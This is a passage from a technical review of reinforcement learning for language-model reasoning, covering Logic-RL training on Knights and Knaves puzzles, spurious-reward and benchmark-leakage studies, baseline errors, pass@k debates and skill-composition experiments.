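Xie and colleagues compared PPO, REINFORCE++ and GRPO on their puzzles. PPO reached the highest accuracy and reward but was 138% slower than REINFORCE++. GRPO was the weakest on nearly every measure. I might not read much into this ranking alone, but a partial check by Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, gives it some weight.

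Le and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter starting model with plain GRPO and reached an average accuracy of 0.75 on puzzles with three to seven people. The REINFORCE++ model averaged 0.91, which fits the ranking, but a modified GRPO that gives less weight to tokens the model was unsure of also reached 0.91. The two groups probably tested under different conditions, since Le and colleagues measured the untrained model's accuracy at 0.13 and Xie and colleagues measured it at about 0.17. The choice of algorithm seems to matter less than how well the developer tunes it.

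### What the training achieved

Training ran for 3,600 steps at a constant learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, with all five puzzle sizes mixed and responses limited to 4,096 tokens. The sampling temperature, which controls how much the rollouts vary, was 0.7. The paper lists a batch size of 8 and two unlabelled values, 8 and 0.001, which match the number of rollouts per puzzle and the drift penalty in the rerun by Yang and colleagues. If each batch contained 8 puzzles, the model saw each puzzle about six times and generated about 230,000 rollouts.

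The table gives the share of puzzles solved, with two well-known reasoning models of early 2025 for comparison.

| People | Before training | After training | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (not in training) | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
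| 8 (not in training) | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Average accuracy rose from 0.19 to 0.89. On eight-person puzzles, which the model had never practised, it rose from 0.01, close to blind guessing, to 0.67. (The paper reports this gain as 0.48, apparently from subtracting the overall average of 0.19 instead of 0.01.) Accuracy fell by 0.13 between seven and eight people, not much more than the 0.11 between six and seven. It would have collapsed at eight if the model had learned a separate trick for each size.

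The trained model beat DeepSeek-R1 on average, but it had been trained on thousands of puzzles of exactly this type, and both comparison models did better on the two largest puzzle sizes. Xie and colleagues also report gains on mathematics contests and a test for memorisation, and both need closer examination. The puzzle scores don't settle whether training created a new skill, because the model could already solve nearly half of the two-person puzzles before training.

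### Longer traces and the missing "aha moment"

The average response grew almost linearly from about 500 tokens to about 2,000 over the first 1,000 training steps. The traces also came to include more checking, summarizing and exploration of alternatives.

DeepSeek's team had described an "aha moment" in R1-Zero, when the model seemed to discover suddenly that it could stop and rethink. Xie and colleagues looked for a similar moment in their model by counting words over the first 1,800 training steps. Words such as "check" and "verify" became more common gradually, without a jump, and the model already showed some self-reflection and exploration by step 10. They concluded that there was probably no sudden moment of discovery, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning gradually amplifies existing habits.

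Word counts are a crude measure of reasoning, however. Responses containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" earned higher rewards than those without, but responses containing "recheck" earned lower rewards, possibly because the model used the word when it was unsure. The unhyphenated spelling "reevaluate" was also associated with worse answers, though it hardly ever appeared.

Yang and colleagues similarly analyzed 4,000 responses from a GRPO-trained 7B model. Words like "check" and "because" were associated with higher rewards, while "assume" and "therefore" were associated with lower ones. The result for "assume" is more likely to reflect puzzle difficulty than any harm from making assumptions, since harder Knights and Knaves puzzles probably require more assumptions and also produce more mistakes.

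Chinese words also began to appear in the traces, although all the training puzzles were in English. Responses that mixed languages generally scored lower, and Xie and colleagues suggest penalizing language mixing.

Responses can get longer during training without becoming more accurate, so accuracy has to be measured directly. Xie and colleagues compared two runs with the same algorithm and starting model. In one, accuracy and reward improved markedly while responses got slightly shorter. In the other, responses kept getting longer while accuracy and reward stayed flat. The runs differed in training settings and puzzle difficulty, so this was not a controlled test of the effect of length.

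### Puzzles too hard to learn from

A group of rollouts is informative only if some succeed and others fail. If the model solves a puzzle with probability p, and the format is no longer an issue, the chance that a group of eight contains both outcomes is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

For p = 0.40, the untrained 7B model's accuracy on three-person puzzles, this is about 98%. For p = 0.02, its accuracy on seven-person puzzles, it is about 15%. At p = 0.99 it drops to about 8%, so easy puzzles stop being useful once the model has mastered them. These figures are approximate because puzzles of the same size vary in difficulty, but they suggest that training on mixed sizes worked because the small puzzles provided most of the early training signal and the larger ones became informative as the model improved.

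Reinforcement learning may not improve a weaker model. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, trained Gemma-3-1B-it, Google's 1-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles. They first taught it the format with 1,000 worked examples, then applied GRPO with eight rollouts per puzzle and a reward of 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy improved little or not at all over four passes through the data. MaxRL, another reinforcement learning algorithm, did no better. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the puzzles. They do not report how many groups of rollouts contained no correct answer, but in a separate experiment on questions that require combining several documents, 93% of groups earned zero reward throughout.

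With plain GRPO, Le and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 0.07 to 0.42 on puzzles with three to seven people, so the failure does not apply to GRPO or small models in general. The starting average of 0.07 was evidently high enough for the model to learn from, helped by its score of 0.10 on the smaller puzzles.

Xu and colleagues improved the Gemma model by changing how it finds its training examples. Their method keeps a pool of partial solutions, divided into paragraphs. It usually asks the model to continue one of these solutions, but sometimes it deletes a paragraph or splices together parts of two attempts. To decide which attempts are promising, the model breaks the puzzle into smaller goals, such as determining one character's role, and writes a simple check for each. Accuracy rose throughout training. With splicing but without the smaller goals, the method did about as well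 as MaxRL alone or worse.

On the document questions, the search made each training step take 4.8 times as long as with GRPO. The model may also be learning from traces that contain gaps, which is a concern if the aim is sound reasoning. A paragraph from one attempt need not follow from a paragraph of another, and the final check covers only the answer.

### Warm-up examples, difficulty order and variety

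Developers who expect too little signal from reinforcement learning often begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions. For logic puzzles, the obvious source is a program that can write an unlimited number of solutions in which every step is correct. Yang and colleagues reproduce one such solution, with lines such as "Assume Harper is a knight" followed by a note on whether a contradiction arises.

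Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, found that solutions generated by a program prepare a model poorly. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 8,000 examples, then trained them by reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems. Models that started with the program's solutions struggled to reach competitive accuracy on Knights and Knaves. Models that started with solutions written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, did better, even though the team kept the roughly 5% of its answers that were wrong.

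Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only select among the approaches a model tries, and a model trained on one rigid style tries very few. To widen the range, they collected the small model's failed attempts, had DeepSeek-V3 analyse the errors, and turned the analysis into 25 reasoning strategies. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote solutions that followed these strategies. Models that started from these solutions did best on the puzzles. In a separate test on synthetic school mathematics, increasing the number of strategies from 4 to 25 while keeping the number of examples fixed also improved the final result.

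More variety does not always help. When the team raised DeepSeek-V3's sampling temperature to 1.6, the solutions became so poor that accuracy was near zero even after reinforcement learning. Variety may also not be the whole explanation, because the program's terse solutions differ from pretraining text, which could make them harder to build on. But training on text closer to the model's own style brought only modest gains, which favours the variety explanation.

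Xie and colleagues needed no special warm-up because their 7B model could already solve some puzzles of every size. The Gemma result suggests that a warm-up is not always enough, even when it is necessary. To check whether a model needs one, a developer can sample several rollouts per puzzle before training and count the puzzles it solves at least once, which takes little compute.

A second choice is whether to start with easy puzzles and work up, which researchers call curriculum learning. Logic-RL reports an experiment that gives much weaker support for this than its opening summary, which states that a well-designed curriculum "always outperforms random shuffle". Xie and colleagues trained one model on three-person puzzles, then four, and so on up to seven, and another on all sizes at once. The curriculum gave slightly higher scores in the middle of training and made a negligible difference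 early on. They conclude that the evidence does not establish a practical need for a curriculum, and they trained their main model on a mixture of sizes. A curriculum might matter more for a model that can solve only the smallest puzzles, but the model in this experiment could already solve some larger ones.

The remaining choice is whether to train on one puzzle family or many. In Knights and Knaves, every unknown has only two possible values, so a model can always try both and look for a contradiction. A mixture of families rewards this habit only on puzzles where it works. Three collections from 2025 make training on many families practical. *Reasoning Gym* offers more than 100 problem generators with automatic checkers, *SynLogic* covers 35 kinds of logic task, and *Enigmata* covers 36. *SynLogic* also reported that adding its puzzles to mathematics and programming problems made training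 in those areas more efficient.

Mixing puzzle families has drawbacks too. The experimenter has to build a reliable checker for each family, close its loopholes, and find the range of difficulty the model can learn from. Mixing also makes it harder to work out what the model has learned. With a single family, the experimenter knows exactly which sizes, wordings and rules the model has practised, and can change one of them at a time.

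## Ruling out leaked test problems, weak baselines and uninformative rewards

Training raised Logic-RL's average puzzle accuracy from 0.19 to 0.89. A gain like this can come from better reasoning, but it can also appear when the test problems were in the pretraining data or when the developer underestimated what the untrained model could do. Scores can rise even when the rewards contain no information about which answers are right.

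### Gains from coin tosses and wrong answers

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward with progressively worse ones. They tested the model on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
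| Wrong label | Matching an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

(The first release of the paper gave 24.6 points for wrong labels and 28.8 for correct ones.)

The wrong labels were the model's own most common answers to problems it usually got wrong. Shao and colleagues suggest that training on these labels helped because many were close to the correct answer, so the model was still rewarded for mostly sound work, and because a response had to contain a readable answer to match a label. Neither explanation applies to rewards assigned by coin toss.

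Other model families mostly did not benefit. Llama and OLMo models stayed flat or got worse with random and wrong-label rewards, and the two OLMo models improved significantly only with correct ones. The effect also weakened on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. That test has only 30 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

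### Why random rewards can help

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its responses to MATH-500 contained code, although the model could not run it and had to predict the output itself. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to about 95%. Making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% with no training, while the same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. With correct rewards, code use rose at first and then declined as the model got better at solving problems in words, so training with correct rewards seems to have done more than reinforce the habit.

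Code use does not fully explain the gains, though. When the team withheld the reward from any response containing Python, format rewards stopped helping, but rewarding wrong labels still improved MATH-500 scores as much as before. Discouraging repetitive text also improved the two Qwen2.5-Math models, though it did little for the other models tested or made them worse.

Shao and colleagues think GRPO's clipping explains why random rewards favour some habits, even though they push each token's probability up as often as down. Suppose the clipping limit ε is 0.2 and a token starts with probability 0.02. Once updates lift the probability above 0.024, clipping cancels further upward pushes but not downward ones, so it tends to fall back. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never cancels upward pushes. It does cancel downward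 pushes if the probability drops below 0.68. Over many updates, whatever the model already tends to write becomes more likely. Without clipping, the average gain over several runs disappeared, although a few runs still improved.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler setting, a choice between two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while the older REINFORCE algorithm did not.

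In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation. They derive limits on the size of the clipping bias and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's output less varied, which does not by itself make it more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so the effect may be less specific to Qwen2.5 than it first appeared. The cause remains unsettled, but a developer can measure the effect without knowing it.

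### Testing for leaked problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspected that Qwen2.5 had seen the benchmark problems in pretraining. They gave models the first part of each problem and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word. In one example, the prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

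The table shows results when the models saw the first 60% of each problem. LiveMathBench is a collection released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5.

| Model and test set | Rest of problem reproduced exactly | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

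The first row is very hard to explain without leakage. The plain Qwen2.5-7B also completed a third of the problems from the AMC, another American contest, which is a reason for caution about the contest gains that Xie and colleagues reported for a model from the same family. The test is easy to run and needs no access to the training data, but it detects only near-verbatim recall, so a model could pass it after seeing paraphrased problems.

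Wu and colleagues wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, to produce problems that could not have leaked. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into random expressions with 1 to 20 operations. There are 1,000 problems for each number of operations. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of the five-operation problems and, separately, on 700 of the ten-operation problems, keeping the other 300 of each for testing.

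The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never have been positive. The accurate reward therefore gave partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + 10⁻⁶), 1)

where a is the model's answer and b the true one. An answer of 100.5 when the truth is 100 loses 0.25 for the absolute error and 0.0025 for the relative error, and scores about 0.75.

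With this reward the model improved steadily, and its ordinary score eventually exceeded the untrained model's best-of-16 score. (The next section discusses such comparisons, called pass@k.) Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding worse answers more highly made performance collapse. On the five-step problems, random and wrong-label rewards produced small gains, which the team attributes to the model learning the format. These gains faded on the ten-step problems.

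Wu and colleagues conclude that leakage is the main reason random rewards worked on MATH-500. Their audit firmly establishes the leakage, but their second experiment, on RandomCalculation, is weaker evidence that leakage explains the result. Besides being new, the RandomCalculation problems consist entirely of long arithmetic, for which writing Python or recognising a theorem may help less than on MATH-500. The accurate reward also gave partial credit, while the random one was a coin toss.

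### Random rewards on fresh problems

More recent results show leakage cannot be the only cause. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its pretraining. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the models had no stored answers to recall.

A copy of the model saved at the end of the main pretraining phase solved 2.5% of the problems. Training with correct rewards raised this by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards by only 4.3. The next copy, trained on 5 billion more tokens from a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, started at 13.5%. Random rewards added 26.8 points to this on average. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four together gained little or nothing. The effect also appeared and disappeared during this later phase, with the average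 change across twelve copies ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeding 10 points for only three.

In another experiment, the team replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from meaningless questions and random rewards, so the successful runs must have improved how it used an ability it already had. Mao and colleagues accept that the improvement could be as shallow as producing answers more reliably.

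*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) classifies questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. But the OLMo results show that answers can change this way without a leak, so this classification needs separate evidence, such as results from the truncated-problem test.

Anyone training on logic puzzles still needs a random-reward run, even if the puzzles are new. The OLMo experiments also cast doubt on simply sorting model families into those that respond to random rewards and those that don't. Shao and colleagues saw no gains from random rewards in OLMo2-7B on MATH-500, but in the OLMo experiments, checkpoints of the same model responded differently depending on when the researchers saved them.

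### Untrained models that score too low

A gain is the trained model's score minus its starting score, so an error in the starting score distorts the gain as much as an error in the final one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, with those in official releases or standardised evaluations. In most of the papers, the starting score was too low for readers to tell how much the training had helped. In several cases, the trained model did worse than a properly measured untrained one.

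*Spurious Rewards* shows how much a reported gain can depend on the baseline. It gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a starting score of 49.4%, while the standardised evaluation that Chandak and colleagues relied on scored the same model at 64.3%. Training with random rewards raised the score to 70.8%, which is a gain of 21.4 points from the lower baseline but 6.5 from the higher one. The gain from correct rewards likewise falls from 29.1 points to 14.2.

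This subtraction is rough, because the trained model might also score higher under the other evaluation. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun the trained models, so their critique shows that the evidence for the gains was inadequate, and not that the gains were zero. But Shao and colleagues' own appendix points the same way. They tried five prompts on the untrained model:

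| Prompt | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Sober | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The best prompt, which was meaningless filler, brought the model within two points of its score after random-reward training with the default prompt. Training with correct rewards led to similar final scores under each of the first three prompts, so the apparent gain depended heavily on the choice of prompt. Wu and colleagues likewise found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without the standard chat template, the markup that separates a user's turn from the model's. They think much of its apparent gain came from adapting to that template.

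A baseline can also be too low because the checker can't read some of the model's answers. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of puzzles but puts its answer where the checker can read it only 60% of the time, regardless of the puzzle's difficulty. It will score 24%, and training that teaches it only the format will raise this to 40%. One remedy is to force the format on the untrained model. Once it has finished its reasoning, the experimenter adds the opening answer tag and each character's name, and lets the model choose only between "knight" and "knave". The Tic-Tac-Toe study in "Reading the computation inside the model" uses this type of control. Dropping the unreadable responses is a poor substitute, because they may come disproportionately from the hardest puzzles.

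### Controls for a score gain

| Control | Sign that the gain is not what it seems |
|---|---|
| Newly generated problems | The gain on a public benchmark shrinks sharply on new problems of similar difficulty |
| At least two model families | Only one family improves |
| Random-reward runs | Their average gain is close to the gain from correct rewards |
| Well-prompted baseline | The gap narrows when both models get the prompt that suits them best |
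| Forced-format baseline | The untrained model catches up once the checker can read all its answers |

Developers are most likely to skip the random-reward run, since it takes as much compute as the real run. Each run in *Spurious Rewards* took about a day on eight A100 processors, but the paper's 2026 conference version still recommends random-reward runs as a routine control. For a reward like Logic-RL's, which adds a format score to an answer score, a sensible control keeps the true format score and sets the answer score to +2 or −1.5 by coin toss. The difference between this run and the real one estimates what the model gained from learning which answers were right.

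One run with random rewards is not enough, because half of the OLMo runs improved sharply and half did not. Developers should average over several runs rather than report only the best, since picking a run by its test score reintroduces information about the correct answers. If correct rewards do much better than random ones, the training signal mattered, but the model may still have learned a shortcut that happens to give right answers.

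### New puzzles of a familiar type

A newly generated puzzle can repeat logic that the model was already trained on. In a two-person puzzle, each statement is either true or false under each of the four assignments of roles. That allows 16 logically different statements per character and 256 pairs, of which only 108 give a puzzle with exactly one solution. A program can generate endless variations by changing names and wording, but each will be logically equivalent to one of these 108. With three characters, there are about 6.6 million such puzzles, though a generator that uses only simple statements will produce far fewer. Developers should therefore compare the puzzles' truth tables as well as their text to keep training and test sets separate.

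Even a puzzle with a new truth table belongs to a type that the model has practised. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in well-known problems, but stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that models trained on a benchmark's training problems scored nearly as well as models trained directly on its test problems. If new problems of the same type are that close to the practised ones, a high score on them shows that the model has mastered the type, but not what method it uses.

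## Finding out whether training added a skill or improved selection

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's puzzle score by teaching it something it could not do before, or by making it better at choosing among approaches it could already take. If a base model solves a puzzle once in fifty attempts, it can already reach the answer, and training may only make it do so more often. Ordinary accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Researchers therefore give the base model many more attempts to see whether it can already solve the puzzle, or they withhold a combination of skills from its earlier training and check whether the model learns it during reinforcement learning.

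### Giving the base model more attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass@k is the average of this over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose that a test has only two problems, and that training changes the chance of solving them like this:

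| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at seven attempts and almost always solves both problems in 256. Training made the model more reliable on problem A but left it unable to solve problem B. The trained model is therefore the better choice for a user who wants one answer, while the base model is better for someone who can run hundreds of attempts and check the answers automatically.

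In practice nobody knows p, so the experimenter samples n attempts at each problem, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number c that are correct. The standard estimate for one problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k different attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. This estimator is unbiased, which means that it equals the true value on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) demonstrates. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, is too low on average. With four attempts, one of them correct, and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct attempt, so the estimate is 0.50. The shortcut gives 0.44 because it allows the same wrong attempt to be picked twice.

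Pass@k also doesn't show which problems a model solves. A trained model that gains ten problems and loses ten others has the same pass@k as before, so it helps to list the problems each model solves as well as compare the averages.

### Where the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), found a crossover in real models much like the one in the invented example. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions that another group had trained by GRPO on school and contest mathematics. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples. The trained models led at small k on all six mathematics benchmarks, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter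 base model led by about nine points at k = 128.

The pattern also appeared in models trained with other recipes, including one that started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model, and in programming, where a model can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck. As training progressed, pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell. The researchers also measured how probable the trained models' traces were under the base models, and concluded that the base models could already have written them. They think this kind of training makes a model sample correct solutions more efficiently but doesn't enable it to solve problems its base model can't. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve.

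Saying that a skill was "already in the base model" is meaningful only if the model shows it within a realistic number of attempts, because a program that typed random tokens would eventually write every correct proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that their base models needed only 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is few enough for a laboratory to run.

The evidence on programming is also mixed. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, cite a model from another group that outperformed its base model at values of k up to 1,024 and stayed ahead on a programming benchmark. They also report a suspicion that many earlier training runs covered a single subject and ended before the model had explored much.

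### Counting an attempt only if its reasoning is correct

With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. The problem is much worse for Knights and Knaves. A seven-character puzzle has 128 possible assignments, so 256 random guesses will include the correct one 87% of the time, or 63% with eight characters. Pass@256 based on final answers is therefore almost useless for judging what a base model can do on these puzzles. The untrained model in Logic-RL solved 2% of seven-character puzzles, while a single blind guess would be right 0.8% of the time.

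Two months after Yue and colleagues published, Wen and colleagues objected to the crossings, arguing mainly that base models often reach the right answer through wrong or incomplete reasoning. They proposed CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its trace are correct. To apply it at scale, they had another model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge the traces, and they confirmed its reliability with manual checks. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, and the trained model had a higher CoT-pass@k at every k they tested, up to 1,024.

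They also offer a theoretical reason why a reward for answers alone can favour sound reasoning. Suppose that a share s of the model's traces are sound, that sound traces lead to the right answer with probability α, and that unsound ones do so with probability β. In a large GRPO group with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the average advantages are

sound: (1 − s)(α − β) / σ

unsound: −s(α − β) / σ

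where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, the update makes sound traces more likely on average. With s = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, a sound trace gets an average advantage of about +0.97 and an unsound one about −0.24. An unsound trace that happens to reach the right answer still gets +1.18, the same as a sound one that does.

This theorem explains how training can improve reasoning without checking it, but it fits the selection view quite well. If the base model never writes a sound trace for a problem, the group contains none and training has nothing to reinforce. The case for a new ability depends on the experiment, in which the base model failed to produce enough sound traces even with 1,024 attempts.

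That finding is hard to reconcile with what Yue and colleagues found when they read traces by hand. They looked at the hardest problems each model could solve, those with accuracy above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct trace for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the counts were five out of six for the base model, leaving aside one ambiguous case, and four out of six for the trained one. This is direct evidence that base models can solve hard problems through correct reasoning, but the sample is small.

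The two groups may also have applied different standards. Wen and colleagues require a trace to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that has a good idea but skips steps could fail. A developer can avoid much of this dispute on logic puzzles, because a program can check the steps, as described in "Checking whether the written steps are valid".

### Why training loses problems, and how to win some back

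In principle, a model trained with GRPO should still be able to solve any problem that the base model can solve. If each update could average over every possible rollout, any correct approach would become more likely, however rare it was at the start. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) argues that models lose the ability to solve some problems because real training uses only a small number of rollouts.

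The base model solves problem B from the example above 2% of the time, so a group of eight rollouts contains no correct solution 85% of the time. At a success rate of 0.2%, that rises to 98.4%. Such a group gives GRPO no learning signal, so nothing reinforces the rare solution. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same parameters and make the model's output less varied. The model may therefore stop producing correct solutions to B before any appear in a rollout.

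Zhou predicts that the losses will be concentrated on "boundary problems", which the base model solves on fewer than 10% of attempts but has a better than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. When he trained Qwen2.5-7B on contest mathematics with plain GRPO, the model did lose the ability to solve problems of this kind. To counter this, he gives the original base model eight attempts at each training problem. If all eight fail, he replaces the reward-driven update for that problem with a penalty for drifting from the base model. Across three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and coverage at large k compared with plain GRPO.

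The result supports the explanation, but the theory does not prove that GRPO must behave this way. Its conclusions depend on the assumption that training eventually settles on one approach per problem. The remedy also preserves only solutions that the base model already has.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, went further by training models on solutions from a teacher model. They gave each model 256 attempts at each of its training problems and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They then picked ten problems that the model usually needed more than 32 attempts to solve, and ten that it usually failed to solve in 256. The teacher wrote solutions to these twenty problems, and the model trained on them with SFT, then trained with GRPO on a range of problems suited to its current level.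 They ran this cycle three times.

Training that included the teacher's solutions raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, averaged across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. So the range of problems a base model can solve is not fixed, and extending it seems to take surprisingly few examples. However, reinforcement learning alone did not extend it, and the teacher's solutions may have contained ideas that the base models lacked.

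### Teaching skills separately and testing them together

Ordinary mathematics problems make it hard to tell what a base model already knew. Composition experiments avoid this difficulty by teaching a model some skills separately and then testing it on a combination it has never practised.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) describes a 2025 design by Yuan and colleagues that several later groups adapted. Yuan's group trained models on individual string functions, such as f and g, but withheld the composition f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the ability carried over to new settings. If reinforcement learning only made complete solutions more likely, this should have worked only where the models could already write the composition occasionally.

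In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers, then tested them on longer puzzles with 32 attempts at each.

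| Numbers in puzzle | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 94% | 95% | 98% |
| 5 (not in training) | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| 6 (not in training) | 41% | 45% | 45% |

Longer puzzles might require only more of the same procedure, so the team also tested new structures at a familiar length. They removed from training every puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C or any of its four-number extensions, such as A/(B + C) + D. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these forms, starting with A/B + C.

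The base model could already write expressions of the withheld forms, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. Training apparently taught it when to use these forms. Park and colleagues count this as composition, but a supporter of the selection view could count it as better selection.

The structure of a solution also mattered more than its length. When the final operation was a division, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88% of the time if each side of the division combined two numbers, and 61% of the time if it had to divide a single number by a three-number expression. In the second case, the model has to write the division before the expression that makes it useful.

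*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* studies reasoning about facts instead of arithmetic. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) invented thousands of biographies and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions about them. The model had to memorise some facts in training, while others appeared in the prompt. The target task required both kinds. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The model might read the editor's name in the prompt and recall who the partner is.

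The team compared SFT on the combined task with SFT on the two skills separately:

| SFT data | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unpractised relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined task | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
| Separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |

Reinforcement learning on the combined task then changed the ranking. The model that had learned the skills separately improved greatly, while the model that had practised the combined task barely improved. On chains with an unpractised relation, learning the skills separately first worked better however the team split the combined examples between SFT and reinforcement learning. Models that had learned only one of the two skills did not generalise well. But the model that had learned both separately could answer between a quarter and a third of the combined questions before reinforcement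 learning, so many of its rollouts could earn a reward from the start.

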